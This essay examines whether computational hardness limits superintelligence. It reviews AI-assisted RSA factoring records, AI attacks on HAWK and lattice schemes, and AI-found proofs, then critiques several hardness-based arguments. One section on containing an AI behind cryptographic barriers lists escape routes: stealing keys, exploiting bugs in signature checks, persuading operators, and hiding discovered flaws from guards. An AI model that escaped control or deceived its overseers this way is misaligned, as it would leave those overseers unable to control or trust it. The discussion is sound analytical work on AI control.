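RSA encryption uses public numbers made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who can factor such a number can read the messages it protects. The largest one publicly factored had 829 bits (binary digits) from 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to find the factors of an 896-bit number, which he announced in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026).

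All three records used the number field sieve, which grew out of the idea of factoring a number by finding two squares that differ by a multiple of it. To factor 1,649, for example, one can divide 41² and 43² by 1,649, which leaves remainders of 32 and 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product, 6,400, is 80². The product of 41 and 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² differ by a multiple of 1,649. The difference between 114 and 80 is 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649, and 1,649 is 17 × 97. For a large number, the sieve collects billions of relations between numbers that have only small prime factors, then solves a huge system of equations to find a combination that produces squares.

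Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, reported that the 829-bit record took about 2,700 core-years with CADO-NFS, an open-source program. Lu started from the same program to factor RSA-260. In *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo reported that Cognition's AI coding agents helped Lu move the heavy calculations to graphics processors (GPUs), tune the settings and organise the work. The job used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, and took about two weeks. Lu estimates a tenfold saving on sieving, the stage that needs the most computation, and stresses that the work involved no new mathematical attack.

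Weis's record has a similar explanation. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Claude adapted existing factoring software for GPUs. Even the use of GPUs had a precedent, since *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* had already described moving one part of the sieve to a graphics card.

The algorithm's growth rate therefore stayed the same. For a number N, the standard estimate of the steps it takes is:

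exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The last column of the table uses this estimate and leaves out the constant factors that the agents improved. The computing figures for 2026 come from *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the records.

| Number | Bits | Factored | Computing used | Estimated steps, relative to RSA-250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | 2020 | 2,700 core-years | 1 |
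| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | about 13.5 GPU-years | 2.6 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years | 6.7 |
| RSA-1024 | 1,024 | No | | 200 |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 | No | | 2 × 10¹¹ |

In *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall, 2026), Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, gave a similar figure for RSA-260, about three times the computation needed for RSA-250. Factoring a 2,048-bit number, the minimum size now recommended, would take about 10¹² GPU-years at the efficiency of Weis's calculation. Even hardware a million times faster would not quite bring a 1,536-bit number within Weis's budget.

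A further advance in November threatens only old keys. Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways that take less computation to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit keys and to factor the keys themselves (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

Another Google result that month improved the proven bound on the growth rate. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that the best bound with no unproved assumptions dated from 1992 and had exponents of 1/2 where the standard estimate has 1/3 and 2/3. Google's AI system proved a bound with the smaller exponent, 1/3. But the sieve had already been running at about that rate for decades, as Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger pointed out in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026). He added that the proof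 gives no reason to change the recommended key lengths.

### HAWK and structured lattices

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

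Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits would reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, but the growth would still be exponential. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that a reduction of this kind led HAWK's designers to withdraw it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no existing system became less secure.

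Anthropic's lattice result of 30 November improved a growth rate. A lattice is a regular grid of points, often in hundreds of dimensions, and a typical hard problem is to find two points that are close together when the grid is described only by long steps between points. Some encryption systems use lattices with extra symmetry, which makes the keys shorter but may also help an attacker. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on these lattices in quasi-polynomial time.

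A standard example of quasi-polynomial growth is n raised to the power log n. At n = 1,024, with logarithms to base 2, this is 2¹⁰⁰, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps. It still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so the result does not put these problems in BQP. The algorithm also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards that use structured lattices, though the panel expects the attack to improve. The attack on HAWK ended a real proposal without changing its complexity class. The lattice algorithm has a far better growth rate but has so far broken nothing in use.

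The public record may be incomplete. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he was "virtually certain" that AI companies held one or more unpublished codebreaking "bombshells", but he was much less sure what they were. Three days later, Basu and Sabin (2026) noted in *AI's assault on the impossible* that AI had not yet publicly broken any widely used modern encryption.

### Gödel's letter and the search for proofs

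Gödel's 1956 question to von Neumann about proofs of at most n symbols turns theorem proving into a computational problem, though a much less obvious one than factoring. In a formal system, a proof is a list of lines, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A program can check this in time bounded by a fixed power of the proof's length, so the proof is the kind of evidence that NP requires for a "yes" answer.

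The question has to include the length limit as n tally marks. In ordinary digits, a limit of 1,000,000 would take only seven digits, and the proof could be exponentially longer than the question. With tally marks, the problem is also NP-complete, because one can translate a 3-SAT instance into the statement that some assignment satisfies all its conditions. If that statement is true, giving the assignment is enough for a short proof. Without a length limit, no machine can decide in every case whether a proof exists.

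Finding a proof of one famous theorem solves a single instance of Gödel's problem, so it doesn't show how the time needed to solve the problem grows with the length of the proof, but it is still good evidence of what machines can do in practice. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. Their computer-checked proof shows that a fluid obeying these equations can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force.

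The agents worked for a combined 880,000 hours, about a century of nonstop work for one agent. This seems a good example of Bostrom's collective superintelligence, if the term can apply to a narrow domain. How much the agents relied on human work is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it.

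Other proofs from the autumn are about complexity itself. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns a colouring puzzle. Every pair of linked points has a rule that matches each colour of one point with exactly one colour of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point, following the rules from there, and trying another colour if that fails. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from one in which hardly any can.

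OpenAI released a proof on 6 October, along with a version that the Lean program checked. The theorem applies to the problem of splitting people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. A method that people found in the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of such pairs. The theorem implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard, so no machine can do it efficiently unless P = NP.

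The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, from November, concern the permanent of a table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The minus signs allow cancellations, so a computer needs only about 9,000 multiplications for the determinant of a 30 × 30 table. The best known methods for the permanent of an n × n table take around 2ⁿ steps, or about a billion when n is 30. According to Aaronson, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent requires at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) additions and multiplications, where Ω hides a constant factor. If that constant is 1 and the logarithms are natural, this bound does not reach n³ until n is about 530 billion. The bound is a landmark for theory because it eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but it is of little use for estimating the work required for any table that fits in a computer.

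### Faster algorithms within P

AI systems have also produced faster algorithms for problems that were already in P, where a new algorithm can't change the class. Suppose a company wants the cheapest set of cables that connects every town on a map. The best deterministic method took about n × α(n) steps, where α, the inverse Ackermann function, never exceeds 4 for any realistic map. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed the α(n) factor. They write that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas and that they then checked and simplified the argument. Theorists had wanted this algorithm for decades, but in practice it could save at most a small constant factor.

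Multiplying two square tables of numbers has more practical importance. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for tables n numbers wide. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and later researchers reached 2.37. OpenAI's October release included a method with an exponent of 9/4, and on 24 November the company released a proof that no lower exponent is possible. For tables 10,000 numbers wide, n³ is a trillion and n^(9/4) is a billion. Constant factors could easily cancel that advantage, as they did for earlier methods with exponents below Strassen's. Because the lower bound applies to any method, a superintelligence could improve the constants but not the exponent.

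An improved growth rate can make little difference, as with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI reduced the number of steps for a signal of N values from about N × log N to about N × (log N)^0.9999999999999. For a signal of 2⁶⁴ values, that saves less than one step in a trillion, even if the constant factors are the same. In November OpenAI reduced the exponent to roughly one half and proved that this is the best possible for the linear operations it counted. For a signal of a million values, this reduces the logarithmic factor from about 20 to about 4.5.

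### Selected successes, human help and unequal resources

People hear about the problems AI systems solve far more often than the ones they fail to solve. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the study with the clearest success rate, which DeepMind ran in May 2026. DeepMind's best agent solved 9 of 353 open problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős, about 2.5 per cent, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, areas that suit language models. Stronger models have appeared since, so the rate is probably out of date, but nobody has published a comparable rate for the autumn's results.

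The same month, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, Aaronson notes that the model had presumably failed to solve hundreds of other problems, and suggests that it may have found a result within human reach that people had happened to miss. Most mathematicians who worked on the conjecture had tried to prove it, and few experts on such problems knew the number theory needed to refute it. The model's construction gave about n^(1+ε) pairs, with ε around 10⁻³⁸. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

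People also chose the problems and often guided the search. Quanta describes two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who found that a model made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present the problem as easier. Price also had a fresh copy of the model check each proposed solution. By contrast, OpenAI's researcher simply gave the model the unit distance problem and received a correct argument several pages long.

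The resources used by humans and machines are hard to compare. No mathematician can enlist 10,000 colleagues for 88 hours, and few have $100,000 to spend on a single attempt. But people had worked on VP versus VNP since the late 1970s and on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so in total they probably spent far more hours than the machines did. The machines had also learned from what those people wrote. These results are therefore strong evidence that AI systems can now find proofs that people had not found, but weak evidence about how much better they are per hour or per dollar.

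In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The autumn's proofs have made that judgement outdated for precisely stated problems, but they provide less evidence of AI's ability to choose good questions or build new theories.

### Whether people can follow the proofs

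Aaronson argued in 2008 that people could understand a faster mind by watching it in slow motion. Corbin and Yudkowsky had earlier debated whether everything a larger mind understands can be broken into human-sized pieces. None of them had real examples, but mathematicians now have several hundred, including the 372 results in OpenAI's October release.

A computer can verify a proof long before people understand it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the Lean version of that proof at 17.4 million lines. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need 604 days to finish it, but Lean can check it without anyone reading it. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. In November he expected that understanding them might take years.

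The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, sent Aaronson her first impressions of its proof. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It introduces a strange new code, built by a recursive construction that she called "alien craziness". But on that first evening she could already say what the central object was and how it differed from the codes people had tried. At her request, GPT-6 Astra also assembled two key claims about it from statements scattered throughout the paper. Some of the difficulty clearly came from poor writing and would disappear with a better explanation.

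In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026), Henry Yuen describes the deeper difficulty of understanding the ideas behind a machine's proof. In August, an OpenAI model proved a theorem about quantum games that had remained open since Yuen's work in 2016. The proof started where his paper had stopped and used techniques that he thought specialists in other fields probably knew. He guessed that he could check the calculations in an afternoon, but he could not see why anyone would have tried that approach or what else it might prove. The formal version, written in Lean, didn't help with either question. His position resembles that of someone who can follow one of von Neumann's proofs but could not have come up with it, although Yuen expects to understand more with time.

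When people have had more time, they have usually caught up. Nine mathematicians checked the unit distance proof and published a simpler version alongside it. Within weeks, four mathematicians used related ideas to refute a version of another Erdős conjecture. Khanna and colleagues understood the algorithm for connecting towns well enough to simplify it. When OpenAI released a lower bound for the permanent in August, commenters on Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* soon recognised its techniques as classical.

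These cases suggest that people can follow what machines have found, though slowly. The evidence is limited, because the Unique Games proof was only two months old in early December, which is too soon to distinguish a proof that will take ten years to understand from one that nobody ever will. The theorems are also a biased sample, since people had stated nearly all of them in advance, in their own concepts, and the models learned mathematics from human writing. Yudkowsky worried about regularities whose simplest description is too large for a human brain, and these are unlikely to turn up in problems that people thought of themselves. A better test would be a proof that specialists could check line by line but could not summarise at any level, even with years of study and help from AI tutors.

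Understanding proofs slowly could also leave people permanently behind. If each of the 372 results took one specialist a month to understand, the October release would require 31 years of work. Mathematicians could easily share that work, but the companies released more results in November. If new proofs keep arriving faster than people can absorb them, the backlog will grow even if people could understand every proof in it.

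## Arguments from computational hardness to limits on superintelligence

Machines have beaten people at chess, factoring and finding proofs, although the general versions of all three seem hard for any mind. Several writers argue that computational hardness will still keep AI from becoming much more powerful. Some expect it to stall self-improvement, others expect it to make extra intelligence nearly useless, and one hopes to use it to confine an AI.

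### Self-improvement that gets harder

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that surpasses people designs a better machine, which then designs an even better one. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist Ramez Naam replies that the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows faster than the mind's intelligence. He compares this to chemistry, where even the fastest approximate methods for modelling molecules take about N² steps, and supposes that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work.

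In the first version of the essay, from 2014, Naam mistakenly wrote that a mind twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The figure comes from assuming that twice the intelligence does twice the work and that twice the work improves the result by a factor of √2, since √2 ÷ 2 is about 0.71. But this calculation also assumes that the team could only build a mind as intelligent as itself, when it had just built one twice as intelligent. In the updated version, the successor is 40 per cent more intelligent than its designer, and the one after that gains another 19 per cent. The gains keep shrinking, and together they only double the first AI's intelligence.

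The corrected figures can be reproduced by giving the team an intelligence of 1, so that it did 2² = 4 units of work to build a mind of intelligence 2. In the same time, that mind does 8 units of work and builds a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.83, a gain of 41 per cent. The successor does 11.3 units and builds a mind of intelligence 3.36, a gain of 19 per cent. Progress stops at 4, because a mind of intelligence 4 does 16 units of work, which is only enough to design another mind of intelligence 4.

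The ceiling depends heavily on the exponent, which Naam chose by analogy.

| Work needed to design a mind of intelligence N | Ceiling, relative to the first AI |
|---|---|
| N³ | 1.4 times |
| N² | 2 times |
| N^1.5 | 4 times |
| N^1.1 | 1,024 times |

Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless difficulty grows linearly or very nearly so. This is true if takeoff means endless growth, but with an exponent of 1.1, improvement stops only after a thousandfold gain.

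The calculation also assumes that every generation has the same hardware and the same amount of time. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern replies that a mind can always produce a successor as intelligent as itself by copying itself, which rules out the 70 per cent figure, and that it could also obtain more hardware. In Naam's model, a thousand times as much computing power raises the ceiling from 4 to 4,000, provided that all of it can work on the design at once. Given more time but no extra hardware, a mind of intelligence 4 can design one of intelligence 8 in four periods, and that mind can design one of intelligence 16 in eight more. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so N² difficulty slows self-improvement but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go.

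Naam thinks the difficulty might even be exponential. If designing a mind of intelligence N took 2ᴺ units of work, a thousandfold increase in computing would add only about ten units of intelligence. But nobody knows what one unit of intelligence is. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that growth which is exponential on one scale of intelligence is linear on a logarithmic one. Likewise, relabeling a mind of intelligence N as having intelligence 2ᴺ makes the exponential difficulty linear without changing anything about the minds. The exponent in Naam's argument therefore means little until someone fixes the scale.

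Even the original ceiling is high, since a mind of intelligence 4 is four times as capable as the entire team that built the first AI, which would satisfy most definitions of superintelligence. Gwern makes the related point that neither Good nor Vinge needed intelligence to increase forever, only to end up well above ours.

Naam also cites the experience of Intel, which employed tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next generation. This produced decades of steady doubling but no takeoff. The example shows that a feedback loop need not run away. But only the tools in Intel's loop kept improving, while the engineers stayed as clever as before. An AI that redesigned itself would improve both the tools and the designer.

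Walsh made a similar argument from diminishing returns. If the first redesign adds 50 per cent to a system's original intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the system can keep improving itself forever and never exceed twice that original intelligence. He also argued that skill at a task is different from skill at improving oneself. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, for example, but people still had to invent every improvement to deep learning. That was a good observation in 2016, but AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years and doubted only the runaway growth.

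According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad finds that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Kurzweil, who does expect a takeoff, made a similar point to Kevin Kelly. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly reports him saying that each new level of ability takes exponentially more complexity, so the levels arrive at a steady rate. But chess ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the odds in a player's favour by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

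Whether self-improvement speeds up therefore depends on the returns to software research, which nobody can derive from complexity theory. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which leads to better software. According to *the ai explosion might never happen*, each doubling comes sooner than the last if these returns exceed a threshold, and later if they fall short. Even if they exceed it, the returns would eventually worsen and growth would slow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from August 2026, concludes that growth that would reach infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent models suggested.

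### From hard problems to small consequences

A broader argument is that an AI may become the most capable agent in the world, but that this would not matter much. Gwern reconstructs it in eight steps.

1. Most of the tasks an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard complexity classes.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
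4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore have only small long-term effects.
7. If each AI has small effects, all of them together have a small effect.
8. Intelligent machines will therefore make little difference in the long run.

The first step is weak because people rarely need an exact answer to the worst possible instance. Agents can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A self-driving car with worse vision than a person's can measure distances with lasers, and a warehouse owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robots can always locate themselves. The second step depends on what counts as small. Gwern cites a planning program that solved a satisfiability problem with almost 20 million variables and 70 million conditions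 in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the plan into that form.

Gwern objects to the third step on the grounds that complexity classes ignore constant factors. Better code and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster, and a rich agent can buy more chips. This is a good reply for tasks that take n² steps but a poor one for exhaustive search, where even a millionfold speed-up lets the program handle only about 20 more yes-or-no choices.

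The fourth step fails in any competition. A runner can win a race by a hundredth of a second, and a shipping company whose profits are a few per cent of its revenue would gain a great deal by cutting the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes. Gwern also uses the brain as an example. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and psychologists keep finding the roots of human behaviour in other animals, so each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before. Yet together the extra neurons made enough difference that people have travelled to the moon and keep cats as pets.

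Small advantages also accumulate, which undermines the fifth step. Gwern calculates that the best chess engine of 2016 would have scored about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and, if every game is treated as a win or a loss, would have won about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. A 94 per cent score is a large advantage, but a player who wins only 60 per cent of games still wins 68 per cent of five-game matches and about 98 per cent of 101-game matches.

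The seventh step does not account for how easily people can copy software. Producing a world champion at Go takes millions of children to choose from and at least 15 years of training, but anyone with the files can copy a Go program in minutes. Gwern also imagines engineers learning to run simulated human brains on ordinary computers. These minds would have no advantage over people in any complexity class, but a few billion of them would transform the economy.

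Gwern thinks any one of these objections destroys the argument, but they are not equally strong. The objections to the first three steps only weaken it, because they leave some tasks, such as breaking a well-designed code, for which all three steps are true. The objections to the fourth, fifth and seventh steps refute it, because they hold even if every task is as hard as the argument assumes. Refuting the argument removes one reason to expect AI to have small effects, but doesn't prove that the effects will be large.

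One version of the argument is also out of date. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that people who work at the frontier of hard mathematical problems "need never fear for lack of work", and he named chess and Go as the most impressive things that machines could do. Gwern answered that these games are hard in the same technical sense, so Myhrvold's own examples were evidence against his claim. The proofs of 2026 have since added evidence from mathematics.

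Walsh draws a more modest conclusion from complexity. He notes that even exponential growth in computing speed cannot keep up with a method whose running time grows faster than exponentially. Suppose computing speed doubles every year and a program solves the travelling salesman problem by trying every tour. Adding a city to a list of 20 multiplies the number of tours by 20, so computers need 4.3 years of progress to solve the larger problem in the same time. Adding a city to a list of 100 requires 6.6 years. Faster computers don't help with undecidable problems. Walsh grants that shortcuts often work in practice, but he expects that some problems will always be too hard for a superhuman mind to solve well, even approximately. This is almost certainly right, and people cannot solve those problems well either.

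### Hard problems as walls

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, complains in an essay for Pebblebed that "intelligence" has no technical definition, so nobody can prove theorems about it or calculate its limits. "Hardness" does have a technical definition, and a hard problem stays hard however clever the solver is. Adams suggests using such problems to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers do against eavesdroppers. Even without these barriers, he expects an AI to run into enough naturally occurring hard problems to keep it confined, as humans are.

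Adams's complaint about definitions goes a little too far. The score that Genewein and colleagues use, which averages performance over all computable tasks, is a mathematical definition of intelligence, and people have proved theorems about it, although nobody can calculate it exactly. Adams is right that hardness is the more useful concept. But hardness describes a problem at every size, while his claim about natural barriers concerns the particular instances an AI would meet, and most of those might be easy.

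Aaronson's more basic objection, in a passage that Gwern quotes, is that P ≠ NP would limit brains as well as computers, so it implies nothing about which of them would win a conflict. To defeat humanity, machines would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, not an efficient way to solve every NP problem.

A deliberately built barrier is more promising. If a power station obeys only commands that carry its operator's digital signature, and forging a signature is a hard problem, even a superintelligence could not forge one. But it might steal the key, find a bug in the program that checks signatures, or persuade the operator to sign. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency used, according to Edward Snowden's leaks, including intercepting computers in the post, tapping the cables between data centres and planting weaknesses in software. None of them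 requires a mathematical breakthrough. Hard problems can therefore protect one part of a system very well, but an intelligent opponent can still look for another way in.

The barrier also depends on unproven assumptions. Adams relies on P ≠ NP, which he says all serious students of the question believe. A lock requires a stronger assumption, because it must be hard to break for almost every randomly chosen key, not just in the worst case.

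The results of late 2026 should reduce confidence in particular hardness assumptions and cryptographic schemes more than confidence that hard problems exist. ETH and HAWK's claimed key strength had both withstood years of expert scrutiny before AI systems overturned them, though the refutation of ETH did not make any cryptographic scheme easier to break. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP made P ≠ NP seem slightly more likely. For Adams, this is a problem because anyone who builds a box to contain an AI has to rely on a particular scheme, not on hardness in general. The AI inside may also be better than its guards at finding a flaw in the scheme, and it would have no reason to tell them.

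Some security methods don't depend on computational hardness. If two people share a random key as long as their message and use it only once, the encrypted text is equally compatible with every message of that length, so no amount of intelligence can recover the right one. The operator of a power station could similarly use a secret list of random 40-digit passwords, each valid for one command. An AI that made a billion guesses would have a one in 10³¹ chance of hitting the next password. People would still have to deliver the keys and keep them secret, and spies usually succeed by exploiting weaknesses in those steps.

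### Learning to behave like a person

The most ambitious of these arguments is a claimed theorem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues set out to prove that nobody can feasibly build a human-like AI by training it on data.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and the ways people behave in them. The data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, present or future, and some program that behaves like a person is certain to exist. She has to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that chooses acceptable behaviour slightly more often than chance. For situations described by n bits, the program needs to beat chance by only 1/n², or by any other fixed power of 1/n. If n is 100 and one of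 two possible behaviours is acceptable, a program that was right 50.01 per cent of the time would pass. Dr Ingenia also needs only a similarly small probability of finding such a program.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and guarantees that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling which is true is intractable.

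Suppose Dr Ingenia has an efficient method that always works. She can give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, run it many times, and test each resulting program on new strings. If a perfect program exists, one of hers will eventually beat chance, and if not, none will. She would then have an efficient way to solve an NP-hard problem, so her method cannot exist. This argument also depends on the unproved belief that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution.

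Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades can only be a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They apply this conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning as well as to the whole mind. They argue that if engineers could build the parts separately and combine them efficiently, that would be an efficient way to build the whole.

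*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the weak point in the proof, which is that it requires a method to work for any source of examples that a computer can sample efficiently. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work for human behaviour, which is highly structured. For instance, people who play chess nearly always make legal moves.

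Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things that computers already do. If we replace "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs", the proof implies that no program can learn to classify the images in ImageNet, which programs have done successfully since 2012. It would even imply that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular satisfiability problem hard because satisfiability in general is NP-complete, when that problem might be a case of 2-SAT, which is easy.

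One possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms whose results nobody can learn to predict from examples, such as scrambling a message with a cryptographic function. But Guerzhoy points out that people do such things on paper, and that data which included their working would be much easier to learn from. The program for the function may well be in the data too. Successful learning systems also start with built-in preferences that suit their subject, as the networks that first mastered ImageNet did. A proof about human behaviour would therefore have to show that no such preferences can work for it.

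No one seems to have replied directly to Guerzhoy's objection. Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge in the original paper that Perfect-vs-Chance has no special connection to human thinking. To save the theorem, they would have to show that human behaviour is irregular enough to contain puzzles of this kind, and nobody has. The objection therefore seems to defeat the proof, though it doesn't show, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim, that human behaviour is easy to learn.

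Even a corrected theorem would not limit superintelligence very much, because it would only cover machines that learn to act like people from examples of human behaviour. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and became far stronger than human players. The theorem would also not apply to copying a brain from a detailed scan, because a scan contains information that samples of behaviour do not.

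### Forecasts that precision cannot extend

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further and argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. In their view, people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture well enough, partly because past frequencies need not continue, however long anyone records them. They dismiss rising test scores as the result of leaked answers, badly made tests and training aimed at the tests. Leaked answers may well explain some exam results, but not the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before. People also cope with these surroundings without an accurate model of them, so the difficulty of modelling the world does not by itself show that machines will cope worse.

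In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so the future soon depends on details too small to measure. Jeffrey Heninger argued in 2023, for the research group AI Impacts, that this limits what a superintelligence could predict.

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If the instruments are accurate to 0.1 degrees and the forecast becomes useless when it is wrong by 3.2 degrees, it lasts for five doublings, or ten days. Instruments a thousand times as accurate would add ten doublings, extending the forecast to 30 days, and instruments a million times as accurate would extend it to 50 days. Better instruments would help less in the real atmosphere, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested in 1969 that this may limit detailed forecasts to roughly two weeks, however good the instruments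 are.

Predicting billiards runs into a physical limit even sooner. Suppose each collision multiplies the error in a ball's predicted path by ten, and the prediction fails once the error reaches a centimetre.

| Initial error in the ball's position | Collisions anyone can predict |
|---|---|
| A millimetre | 1 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 4 |
| The width of an atom | 8 |
| The smallest that quantum mechanics allows | about 15 |

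Measuring the ball's position ten million times as precisely, to the width of an atom instead of a millimetre, makes its path predictable for seven more collisions. After about fifteen collisions, no mind could predict where the ball will go.

This obstacle comes mainly from measurement and has little to do with complexity classes. The number of digits needed grows only in proportion to the number of collisions, and a computer can handle more digits with little extra computation. But the precision of the measurement must grow exponentially, and a more intelligent mind cannot deduce digits that nobody has measured. Kelly similarly argues in The Technium that no amount of thinking about the existing literature will reveal how cells age, because somebody has to do the experiments.

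Chaos limits control less than it limits prediction. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. A person balancing a broom on one hand cannot predict where it will be in a minute, but can keep it upright with small corrections. A machine that reacts faster can balance a shorter stick. Averages are also often predictable when individual events are not, which is how casinos make money from roulette. And if people can forecast the weather ten days ahead, a rival who can forecast it thirty days ahead has a very valuable advantage, even if the extra accuracy takes enormous resources.

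### How close people are to the limits

Each of these limits applies to people as well as machines. They prevent machines from greatly outperforming people only if people are already close to the limit, and how close people are differs from task to task. On the world tour of 1.9 million places, people using existing programs have found a route so close to the shortest possible that a superintelligence could hardly improve on it. In chess, people are far from the limit, as the engines' lead over Carlsen shows.

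The arguments therefore count against omniscience. No mind will predict the weather on a given day next year, recover a message encrypted with a properly used one-time pad without the key, or build a circuit that decides every sentence of 610 symbols in Stockmeyer and Meyer's language. The arguments also make it unlikely that self-improvement could keep accelerating forever, though none of them shows where it would slow down. But a machine with all these limits could still outperform the best people in almost every field, and so meet the usual definition of superintelligence.
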